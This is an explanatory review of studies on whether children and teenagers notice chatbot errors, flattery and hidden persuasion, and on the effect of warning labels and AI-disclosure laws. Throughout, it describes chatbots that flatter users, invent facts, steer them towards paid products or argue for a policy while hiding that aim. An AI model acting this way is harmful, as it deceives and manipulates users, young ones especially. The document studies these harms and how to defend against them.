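From an early age, children doubt people who have been wrong. According to *Shall I Trust You?*, an experiment on trust in people and robots, 3- and 4-year-olds tend to believe someone who has been accurate before. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* describes a field experiment in which strangers gave children aged 3 to 6 accurate or inaccurate information and tried to get the children to leave with them. Most 5- and 6-year-olds refused to go when the information was wrong, but wrong information had less effect on the 3- and 4-year-olds.

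A child must recognise a chatbot's error before trusting the chatbot less because of it, and young children know too little to recognise most errors. A 5-year-old will probably object if a talking toy calls a cow a horse, but probably not if it is wrong about when dinosaurs lived.

Children's trust in machines also seems to change with age. In *Shall I Trust You?*, children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9 played a game that tested whether they would rely on a human or robot partner. The 3-year-olds trusted the person more readily at first, while the 7-year-olds generally trusted the robot more. In *The Minds That Matter*, children chose between a robot with a mind and a robot with a heart. On factual questions, they began to favour the robot with a mind at about seven and a half, and the preference grew stronger with age. Younger children may therefore be as ready to take facts from a machine that seems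 loving as from one that seems clever. Both experiments used robots, so they are only a rough guide to how children treat chatbots.

Young children are also more likely to treat a talking device as a social partner. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which human-like features led them to do so. In the paper's own study, a teacher of 7- to 9-year-olds described a pupil who could not trust a chatbot built from a story the class had written, because its character had eaten a whole picnic. The pupil was judging the chatbot as one would judge a classmate, and might have trusted a well-mannered one that gave wrong answers.

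To suspect manipulation, a child must also understand that people use messages to persuade. Research on television advertising generally finds that children under about 7 or 8 do not reliably understand that advertisers are trying to persuade them, even if they can tell an advert from a programme. A child who doesn't suspect an obvious advert is unlikely to suspect a friendly chatbot that mentions a toy in conversation. The case for treating under-8s differently from adults is therefore strongest for manipulation, although the evidence comes from television and not from chatbots.

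### From 8 to 12

One finding suggests that older children may need less protection than adults. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which school-age children were more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults were, and their scepticism increased with age. They also cite a study in which children aged 6 to 11 overestimated the intelligence of voice assistants. These findings are compatible, because a child may quickly distrust a machine that is plainly wrong but still assume that one is clever if its mistakes aren't obvious. Most chatbot errors are less obvious, so they may seldom prompt this scepticism.

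Ozturk and colleagues also describe other research in which older children were less inclined than younger ones to see machines as human, but more inclined to trust the information machines gave them. As children grow up, they may therefore become less likely to mistake a chatbot for a friend but more likely to overestimate its reliability.

Ozturk and colleagues had 115 pupils build their own chatbots in workshops in the United States. Seventy-six were about 7 to 9 years old, 24 were 10 to 13 and 15 were 14 to 18. Pupils wrote rules for their chatbot, set sliders for traits such as confidence, and tested the result. The researchers didn't tell pupils that the platform would replace the chatbot's reply with an equally fluent but wrong one if their instructions were unclear or inconsistent.

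The main results concern what the pupils built and how they explained it, although the set-up could also have shown how often children catch false answers. Some pupils clearly noticed errors. One in the middle group said the chatbot had started "hallucinating a lot" and added a rule telling it to double-check its information. The pupil decided the rule had worked because the words "double check the information" then appeared in the chatbot's displayed reasoning, which is weak evidence that it had checked anything. The errors may still have become rarer, because the platform stopped planting them once a pupil's instructions were good enough. A child could conclude from this that a well-written rule stops a chatbot from inventing things, which is at best partly true of ordinary chatbots.

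Pupils in the middle group built 34 chatbots for hobbies and entertainment. They designed five to give incorrect answers and five to talk nonsense or wander off topic. One pupil who had made both a science chatbot and one that was wrong on purpose called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well."

The pupil knew that the answers were false and so had not been fooled. But the remark suggests that surveys about trust could be misread, because a child who says they trust a chatbot may mean that it does what they ask, not that its answers are true. One pupil's remark can't show how common this idea of trust is.

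Younger pupils tended to make their chatbots sound surer. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average confidence setting was 2.68 in the youngest group, 2.62 in the middle group and 2.29 in the oldest. The oldest pupils also made their chatbots more open about their limits than the younger groups did. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that younger pupils may have taken a confident tone as a sign of trustworthiness. At least one understood that it isn't, and turned confidence "way up" on a chatbot designed to be wrong but chose a medium setting for a study chatbot so that it would accept corrections.

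The differences between the groups may not be due to age. The youngest pupils attended a summer programme at five rural primary schools, the middle group went to a two-day university camp, and the oldest took a weekly online course. The older two groups also had lessons on detecting hallucinations, so they knew more about the problem than most children do.

Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives* (2026), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, covered 17 children aged 8 to 17 who had no such lessons. The researchers interviewed all of them, and most also kept media diaries. Many rarely questioned AI answers and often trusted them by default. Billy, who is 10, thought AI companions were "dangerous" and could take over his phone, but this kind of fear won't help a child notice a wrong date or a sales pitch.

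The same study provides the closest evidence on whether children would notice a chatbot promoting a product. Some children recognised obvious advertising, but others struggled to identify marketing within entertainment or influencers' videos. A paid recommendation in a chatbot's answer would probably be at least as hard to notice, since it would look like the rest of the answer. The study included only 17 children, too few to show how many would miss such a recommendation.

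### Spotting bots among classmates

Children can learn to detect AI when someone tells them what to look for and whether they were right. *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with American middle-schoolers, who are usually 11 to 14. In each game, three students chatted anonymously with one another and with three bots, each impersonating one of the students. After each 100-second round, the students voted on whom to eliminate as a bot, and at the end of the game they learned who had been human.

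On the first day, 79.3 percent of votes correctly identified a bot. On the second day, 86.7 percent did, even though the researchers had given the bots more information about each student and the imitations had become closer. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but a more detailed analysis of 215 votes found a significant improvement.

These scores are less impressive than they look, partly because a student choosing at random among the five other players at the start of a game would pick a bot 60 percent of the time. Each student could also easily recognise the bot that was pretending to be them. Majority voting may have raised the scores too, because students could follow a classmate who had identified a bot. The sample was small, with 33 children registered for the summer camp where the researchers ran the experiment.

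The students improved by relying less on how a message sounded and starting to test what its writer knew. On the first day, only 3 percent of their messages used information the bots couldn't have, compared with 15 percent on the second. One student asked what colour the wall was and how many people were in the chat, and found that a bot would answer six to the second question when only three of the players were human.

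Children using an ordinary chatbot get no hint that something is wrong, and nobody tells them the answer at the end. Skill at spotting a bot may not transfer either. Asking about the wall can reveal that a classmate is a bot, but not whether the bot is right about photosynthesis or whether a company has paid for it to recommend a game.

### From 13 to 17

*The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct test of how teenagers judge a chatbot's answers. The researchers gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six science problems to explore with ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. The pupils rated every answer, and the researchers separately judged whether it explained the science or gave only vague or isolated information. Pupils accepted 71.4 percent of the poor answers as useful, against 75.9 percent of the good ones. Their average sensitivity (d′),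 which measures how well they told good answers from poor ones, was 0.07, no better than chance.

The way the researchers scored the ratings weakens this result. Pupils could rate an answer as not useful at all, as general or incomplete, or as providing what they needed, and the researchers counted both the second and third options as accepting the answer. They recorded a failure to detect the problem even when a pupil correctly rated a vague answer "general or incomplete", so the pupils may have noticed more than the scores show.

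However, pupils often did not act on what they noticed. When they recognised that an answer was unsatisfactory, they asked a follow-up question only 31.8 percent of the time. Before using ChatGPT, they had judged prompts suggested by the researchers, and they later used 75.9 percent of those they had considered inefficient. They had an hour to finish six problems, so they may have wanted to move on to the next one.

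Pupils who viewed AI more favourably or felt more confident about the subject were worse at telling good answers from poor ones. Pupils who thought AI took more effort to use asked more follow-up questions. All the pupils came from four schools in one region of France. The experiment compared informative answers with vague ones rather than true answers with false ones, so it shows little about whether teenagers catch hallucinations.

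### What young people report

Surveys of teenagers have much larger samples, but like surveys of adults they mostly measure general awareness. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 64 percent used chatbots, and 95 percent had heard at least a little about them. About a quarter felt extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots. They may have meant that they can spot a false answer, or only that they can get a chatbot to write an essay.

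Pew also asked teenagers who expected AI to be bad for society to explain why. About one in ten mentioned misinformation or the difficulty of telling what is real, while more mentioned lost jobs or people relying too much on AI. Since 26 percent of teenagers expected a negative effect, that one in ten is roughly 3 percent of all teenagers. They gave the reasons that came to mind first, so the low figure does not measure how many knew about these problems.

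In Britain, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 52 percent of teenagers felt confident that they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of these confident teenagers failed to identify an AI-generated image when tested. Judging whether they were better at this than other teenagers would also require the failure rate among those who weren't confident. Among AI users aged 13 to 17, 40 percent would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a person, and 43 percent would trust it less. Neither group is clearly right, because an article's reliability also depends on who checks it.

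*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, has the most direct survey question about false answers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger protections for children online, asked them whether AI can tell true things from false ones. Only 35 percent said it can't, which the survey counts as correct, while 42 percent said it can and 23 percent didn't know. Children who considered themselves very knowledgeable about AI did hardly better, with 37 percent correct.

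The question is a blunt one. Current models get most easy questions right, so a child who thinks AI can "probably" tell true from false may mean only that chatbots are usually accurate. The results still count against the claim that young people generally know chatbots can't be relied on to recognise a falsehood. The published figures for this question also combine all ages from 9 to 17, so they cannot show whether 17-year-olds know more than 9-year-olds. The survey does divide other answers by age:

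| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Have asked AI about their health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 29% | 39% | 48% |
| School has discussed how to tell if AI information is accurate | 42% | 58% | 58% |
| A chatbot has shown them something they felt was unsuitable | 16% | 13% | 21% |

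(The second and third rows cover only children who use AI, and the last row only those who have used chatbots.)

Older teenagers use AI for more serious questions, but 16- and 17-year-olds are no more likely than 13- to 15-year-olds to have heard from their school about judging its accuracy.

An earlier survey, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), found that half of Americans aged 13 to 17 distrusted the advice of AI companions. Younger teenagers trusted it significantly more than older ones did. This difference is some evidence against treating everyone under 18 alike, but older teenagers may be warier without being better at detecting bad advice.

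### Flattery and hidden aims

The leading experiments on sycophancy and manipulation recruited adults. The average participant in the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues was 35.6 years old, De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps on adults, and Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters. No published experiment appears to have tested whether anyone under 18 notices a chatbot's flattery or hidden aim. The high-school seniors in an Estonian experiment on AI literacy, which people often cite as evidence about teenagers, were also adults, aged 18 and 19.

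Teenagers may be no worse than adults at noticing sycophancy, because adults do so badly. In a study by Bo and colleagues, only 7 of 24 undergraduates described signs of it. If teenagers did equally badly, a court that rightly found the danger not obvious to minors would have little reason to find it obvious to adults.

Young people may still suffer more from a failure that both groups miss. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* quotes Common Sense Media's argument that sycophantic companions are a particular concern because adolescents "are still developing critical thinking skills and emotional regulation". This is plausible, but it is not a finding about whether teenagers recognise sycophancy.

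Surveys of companion users offer only indirect evidence. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), 34 percent of teenage users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion "said or done". These teenagers had noticed something wrong, though the figure doesn't show what. The rest reported no discomfort, but Common Sense Media cautions that teenagers may not see inappropriate content as a problem, or may not want to report it. Flattery is especially unlikely to show up in such a survey, because praise seldom makes people uncomfortable.

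Even when young people notice something wrong, they often don't tell an adult. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17 percent of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had seen something from a chatbot that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

### Experience and attachment

A developer could argue that teenagers need less protection than adults because they have more experience with chatbots. About half of American adults use them, compared with 64 percent of teenagers in the Pew survey. Teenagers also use them heavily for schoolwork, so teachers' marking could give them feedback that most adult users lack. A student whose chatbot gets the causes of the First World War wrong may learn of the error within a week, whereas an adult who gets a wrong answer about a tax rule may never find out.

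How much young people learn from using AI depends on how they use it. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70 percent of American teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork, nearly two thirds of them in ways that hand over critical thinking. A pupil who submits an AI's answer without reading it closely may blame a low mark on the topic or the teacher rather than on the AI. The French pupils who liked AI most were the worst at judging its answers, and children who thought they knew a lot about AI knew little more about its limits than other children did. Neither study measured experience directly, but both suggest that enthusiasm for AI or familiarity with it doesn't make young people better at judging it.

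Experience with using chatbots for homework may also be of little help when a teenager is upset. Psychologists who study adolescence generally find that by about 16, people reason roughly as well as adults when they are calm and have time, but that their self-control under strong emotion continues to develop into adulthood. A 16-year-old may therefore reason well when checking a chemistry answer at a desk, but be easier to sway when asking a companion chatbot at midnight whether to forgive a boyfriend. This is a prediction, because the research did not involve chatbots or measure how often they sway teenagers.

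Only a minority of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, 12 percent in the Pew survey. Common Sense Media's figures are higher, partly because it surveyed only AI users and asked more broadly about discussing feelings or personal problems. A quarter of the young people who had done so sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did. They may have been right, since a chatbot can be patient and attentive, but someone who feels understood has less reason to question whether the chatbot should be agreeing with them.

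Most young people have someone who might contradict a flattering chatbot. In the 2026 survey, 56 percent said they would talk first to a trusted adult about their feelings, 32 percent to a friend and 5 percent to a chatbot. Among those least happy with their lives, 16 percent chose a chatbot. Among young AI users, 22 percent of those who found it hard to make friends felt that AI understood them better than most people did, compared with 8 percent of those who made friends easily. Adults who detect sycophancy often do so by comparing a chatbot's reply with another opinion. The teenagers most attached to a chatbot may have the fewest other opinions to compare its replies with, although the survey can't show whether loneliness leads to the attachment or the other way round.

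Attachment may also put teenagers at risk even if they distrust companions' advice, as half of them do. A teenager can doubt a companion's facts and still keep talking when prompted to stay, as some adults did in the study by De Freitas and colleagues.

A presumption in favour of minors makes most sense where evidence is missing, because it decides who has to provide that evidence. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer who believes that 17-year-olds recognise invented citations could test them alongside adults and bring the results to court. Existing research gives no strong reason to expect the 17-year-olds to do worse than the adults. The developer would find it much harder to show that a 9-year-old recognises a paid recommendation.

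Age-based rules are also harder to apply to a product than to a lawsuit. A court can establish how old an injured child was, but a company often has only the age on the account. Caleb, a 9-year-old in Revealing Reality's study, has an account on the gaming platform Roblox that lists him as 16 or 17, because a friend apparently used AI to get past the age check. If a company showed a warning only to accounts registered to younger children, Caleb would not see it.

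## What warnings can achieve

Warnings often change little even when people see them. Researchers have tested notices about false answers, flattery and persuasion on more than 10,000 people. Warnings about persuasion have worked best so far. Notices that only identify a chatbot as AI, which several laws now require, have made almost no difference.

### How a warning can fail

Michael Wogalter, a psychologist who studied product labels and safety signs, treated a warning as a message that has to get through several stages. The reader must notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. If 80 percent of the readers who reach each of these four stages get through it, about 41 percent (0.8⁴) of all readers act on the warning.

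The line "ChatGPT can make mistakes", in small type near a text box, can fail as a warning in several ways. A user who is busy typing may never look at it. Another may read it and think of typing errors or outdated news, not an invented court case. A third may understand it but, after months of good answers, not believe that it matters. A user who does believe it may have ten minutes left to finish the task and no idea where to check the answer.

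Knowing which stage failed is useful, because larger type won't help someone who doesn't know how to check. But researchers don't always measure this. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers were ineffective in a study of 52 people, most of them young and technically literate. The study relied on participants' own ratings and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer, so the disclaimer could have failed at any stage.

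People also respond less to a notice the more often they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. According to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), most quantitative studies of security and privacy notices have found that users dismiss them more often than they should. Some researchers blame habituation, and others think users misunderstand the notices. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people quickly became used to repeated warnings that looked alike.

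Users can understandably learn to ignore the fixed notice on a chatbot's page. If a chatbot is wrong twice in 100 answers, the notice also appears beside the 98 correct ones and does not show which two are wrong. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that changing a warning's appearance slows this habituation. It also cites a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded warnings less if the warnings did not interrupt a task. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a browser extension that warns ChatGPT and Claude users about risks, recommends saving warnings for serious concerns and limiting repeats. Most experiments on AI warnings last only one session, so they measure how people respond before they have had much time to habituate.

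Safety engineers treat warnings as a last resort because they depend on so many people doing the right thing. Engineers usually try to remove a hazard first, then guard against it, and warn only about whatever danger remains. The maker of a meat grinder might first make the opening too narrow for a hand, then fit a guard, and finally add a sign. A chatbot developer could train the model not to invent citations, then have software check that each citation exists before the answer appears, and finally warn users that the check can miss fake ones. Similarly, under the Restatement, a warning is generally not an adequate substitute for a reasonable design change that would remove the risk.

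This order is harder to follow for persuasion, because a chatbot that can explain the case for a tax cut can also argue for one. A developer can't remove the danger without also making the chatbot worse at explaining.

### Warnings about false answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a notice almost identical to the one Riehl saw below his text box. The researchers showed 419 Americans 18 answers from GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Six were true, six contained subtle inventions and six contained glaring ones. For example, when the question was about the sun's colour from space, the true answer was white, the subtle invention was pale violet, and the glaring one was neon green, which space agencies were supposedly keeping secret. About half the participants saw the notice with every answer. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

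| Average accuracy rating | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle inventions | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Glaring inventions | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of true answers unchanged, so it made people better at telling them apart, not just more suspicious. This is good evidence that a general notice can help, but the effect was small. People who saw the warning still rated the subtle inventions just above the middle of the scale. They clicked "dislike" more often because of the warning, but it had little effect on how often they clicked "like" or "share".

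The set-up also favoured the warning. Participants had to judge the accuracy of every answer, and two thirds of the answers were false. In ordinary use, nobody asks users to rate the answers, and most answers are right.

A field test in a university course gave less certain results. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 199 students in a Canadian database course a GPT-4 chatbot tutor. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy." Students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor often gave poor advice on this question, which the researchers had not planned.

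Students who saw no reminders lost an average of 0.14 marks out of 1 after consulting the tutor, compared with 0.05 for those who saw them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students with reminders also changed slightly fewer of their answers, but this could easily be due to chance. The tutor was very unreliable on this question and ignoring it was often the best choice, so the results can't show whether the reminders helped students recognise bad advice or just made them readier to ignore any advice.

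These students already knew that chatbots make mistakes. Before the task, they rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy below the midpoint, at 3.15 on a seven-point scale. They still lost marks after using the tutor, and they became more confident in their answers. Some didn't see checking as their job. One wanted a guarantee that the tutor, not the student, would be responsible for any mistakes.

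The researchers also showed some students the tutor's instructions, either in full or as a summary of its goals and restrictions. Neither version improved their marks. Both raised expectations of how helpful the tutor would be, and these students' opinion of it fell further after they used it. A notice that explains what a system is for may therefore partly promote it.

A longer explanation of AI's limits may even do harm. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested 36 Estonian high-school seniors aged 18 and 19. One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The other read only a general introduction. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, and half of the suggestions were wrong.

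| | General introduction | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The rise in underreliance was statistically significant, but the fall in overreliance was not. Students who read the literacy text rejected more of ChatGPT's suggestions but were worse at choosing which to reject. On these averages, their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.7 to 0.4. The study had only 36 students, so the true effect on either kind of error could be much larger or smaller. Puppart and Aru note that short texts did reduce overreliance in earlier experiments with simulated AI systems. In one, a five-minute text also reduced underreliance.

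Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones. Telling people to slow down might therefore produce the same trade-off, although the students may have taken longer because they were already doubtful.

The literacy text made students feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limits. They may have already known the limits, in which case the text added little on the subject that mattered most. Some students didn't really read it. Five of them, about a fifth of those who received the text, finished it in under 30 seconds, while the rest took more than four minutes on average. Puppart and Aru excluded those five, but outside an experiment, people who skip such a text can still use ChatGPT.

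### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran the largest single test of warnings about sycophancy. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real quarrel from their own life with a chatbot that took their side. It had much the same instructions as the approving chatbot in the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

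- *AI label:* "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- *Sycophancy warning:* a statement that the chatbot is AI, followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- *Sycophancy and harm warning:* the sycophancy warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table compares each group with the people who saw no label, in standard deviations. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

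| | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | no detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| How right participants felt | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
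| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The AI label had no detectable effect. The two sycophancy warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but did not reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influences them, but their experiment doesn't establish that warnings affect perception more than influence. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and three of the confidence intervals for the sycophancy warnings include a beneficial effect larger than this. The warnings also reduced how objective the chatbot seemed by 0.11 and how right people felt by 0.08 or 0.09. These estimates are close, although only the effect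 on objectivity is statistically significant.

Still, any benefit was probably modest. Even a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations, the largest in the table's ranges, would move an average participant only from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd in how right they felt. The researchers also had no group with an impartial chatbot, so they couldn't measure what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed.

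Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) provide stronger evidence for the gap between noticing bias and resisting its influence. They pooled tests of six interventions on 3,982 people. On average, the interventions reduced how objective a sycophantic chatbot seemed by 0.23 standard deviations, but reduced attitude change by only 0.04. They partly corrected *sycophancy blindness*, the failure to see bias in a chatbot that agrees with you, but the chatbot still influenced people almost as much. Spearing and colleagues found a similar gap.

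In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a perfect reasoner who knew about the flattery largely allowed for it. Real people may not, because of what Ibrahim and colleagues call the *third-person effect*, in which people accept that others can be influenced but doubt that they can be. Someone can read a warning, agree that chatbots flatter people and still believe that this chatbot is right about the quarrel with their sister.

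Flattery may also influence people through feelings that warnings don't change. The sycophancy warnings did not significantly change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery still influenced people who had recognised it as insincere.

They also suggest that a label can make users rely on a system more by giving them a false sense that they understand it. They cite two studies for this, but in one of them, the Estonian experiment, students who read the literacy text accepted less of ChatGPT's advice.

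### Warnings about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand had more success. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change participants' views on housing policy or one of 15 other political topics. Some participants first read a short warning that a chatbot can have motives other than accuracy, that someone can prompt it to persuade or manipulate, and that it may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced attitude change by 48 percent on average (confidence interval 37 to 59 percent).

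In absolute terms, the warning reduced the shift in attitudes by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Without a warning, attitudes moved by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter of the effect than a half. The two fractions differ because Orchinik and Rand converted each result to a percentage before averaging. The warning may have removed a smaller share of the effect on topics where the chatbot was more persuasive, though their tests showed no clear sign that its effectiveness varied.

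In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot had been told to argue for, but this worked no better than the general warning. People's overall trust in generative AI did not fall significantly in either experiment, so the warning doesn't seem to have worked by making them suspicious of all AI. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also made people resist good arguments from an honest chatbot, which would be the equivalent of rejecting a right answer.

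*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a warning of this kind with a plain AI label. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

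| | No label | AI label | AI label and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |

The AI label had practically no effect, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People had noticed the label, since 98 percent of those shown it remembered it. But in every group, at least 98 percent already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Almost 30 percent of the people shown no label thought they remembered one.

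People who read the instructions were more aware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, in which people resist once they recognise what a speaker wants. Those who read the instructions did not become much angrier or leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label. The chatbot still moved them by 6.3 points, even though they had read that it would try to hide its aim.

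Warnings can also appear while manipulation is happening. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a system that monitors a conversation and alerts the user when it detects manipulation. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI. At set points, the AI flattered them, favoured a brand or used other manipulative tactics. People without any help followed 71.7 percent of its slanted recommendations, while those who received simple alerts followed 53.7 percent. A briefing beforehand made no significant difference. Alerts that required a written response also made no significant difference, though they did not do significantly worse than the simple ones.

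The alerts seem to have helped people resist manipulation without helping them notice it. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80 percent never correctly flagged one, and people who received alerts did not flag more messages than the others. Sycophancy was especially hard to catch, with participants flagging only 4 percent of the sycophantic messages and following 77 percent of the recommendations that came with them. Each group had only about 30 people, so the benefit of the simple alerts should be tested in a larger study.

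### Why some warnings work better than others

The difference between the effects of warnings about flattery and warnings about persuasion may be smaller than it looks, because the studies report them in different units. Orchinik and Rand report a 48 percent reduction, or 2 points, while Ibrahim and colleagues report effects in standard deviations. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 6.8 points on the attitude scale equalled 0.25 standard deviations. If Orchinik and Rand's scale was similar, their reduction was about 0.08 standard deviations, nearly the same as the effect of the sycophancy warnings on how right people felt. Small effects were also easier to detect in Orchinik and Rand's study, because they measured attitudes before and after the conversation, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured how right people felt only afterwards, with a single question.

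Even so, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's warning had a much larger effect, and the pooled effect of the interventions against sycophancy was close to zero. This may be because people find it easier to use a warning against a chatbot that disagrees with them than against one that agrees. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against people's existing views, except when those views were near the middle of the scale. Their warning therefore gave people a reason to keep their opinions, whereas a warning about flattery gives people a reason to doubt themselves.

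Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their warning worked better on people who had initially opposed the policy their chatbot argued for. If the warning depended on the chatbot being an opponent, it should have been less effective for people who already agreed with the chatbot. But the chatbot did not praise participants, so people might still find it harder to resist one that both agrees with them and flatters them.

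Naming a motive in a warning may also help. The persuasion warnings said that someone may want the chatbot to change people's minds. The sycophancy banners described a behaviour and its harms but not the reason for it. A banner might work better if it explained that a chatbot can learn in training to flatter because people approve of agreeable answers, or that flattery keeps customers coming back.

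However, a motive is not always enough. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a realistic shopping experiment with sponsored products in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that they were being steered. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. A person who asks for running shoes under $100 may see the label and still buy the recommended pair, because they need shoes and have no better suggestion, whereas in a political conversation people can resist by keeping the opinion they already had. Telling people that the suggestions from Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing assistant were biased also did not reduce its influence.

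Participants who read a warning about persuasion and then answer the same political question again may also guess that the researchers hope their answer won't change. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment had participants decide which of two charities should receive $100, which makes the result a little harder to dismiss as an attempt to please the researchers. But the main result combined this decision with four survey questions.

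The same problem affects the research on flattery. After reading that a chatbot may agree with them even when they are wrong, people can easily guess how researchers expect them to rate its objectivity, but less easily how they are expected to feel about their own quarrel. This difference could explain some of the apparent gap between perception and influence. Researchers could test this by giving the same kind of warning to people talking with a flattering chatbot and people talking with an argumentative one, and measuring the same attitude before and after.

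### Laws that require a notice

Several recent laws require companies to tell people that a chatbot is AI. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires notices for users of all ages at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours as it continues.

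Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system such as a chatbot.

These notices will probably do little to reduce a chatbot's influence on adults who have chosen to use it. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a plain AI label made no detectable difference to what people believed. Nearly everyone in the British study knew they were talking to AI anyway. A notice is more useful to someone who doesn't know, such as a caller who hears a natural voice or a customer in a support chat that uses a human name. California's rule for adults applies only where people could be misled, while New York's also covers people who have deliberately opened an AI companion app.

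The laws may still be worthwhile for other reasons. People have an interest in knowing what they are talking to, even if it doesn't change their opinions. A reminder to take a break might also shorten a long session. Neither experiment tested this, or the effect of any notice repeated over weeks.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose that regulators require chatbots to disclose their aims, and point to EU rules that require political adverts to name their sponsor and explain how personal data was used to target them. A similar rule would require the shopping assistant to disclose the shoe company's payment. The shopping experiment suggests that many people would follow the recommendation anyway.

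A rule requiring companies to disclose a chatbot's purpose relies on them to describe their aims honestly, and they have reasons not to. People who read the instructions given to a campaign's chatbot thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit. They also note that an honest campaign, such as a health department's, could expect to persuade fewer people if it disclosed its chatbot's purpose.

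Requiring disclosure of aims would do less to reduce sycophancy, because a chatbot can flatter users without anyone planning it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue for changing the models, for example so that they offer several perspectives or ask questions before taking the user's side. In court, a developer could cite the banner experiment to argue that a warning about flattery would not have prevented the harm, while the user's lawyer could cite it to support a claim that the chatbot was defectively designed.

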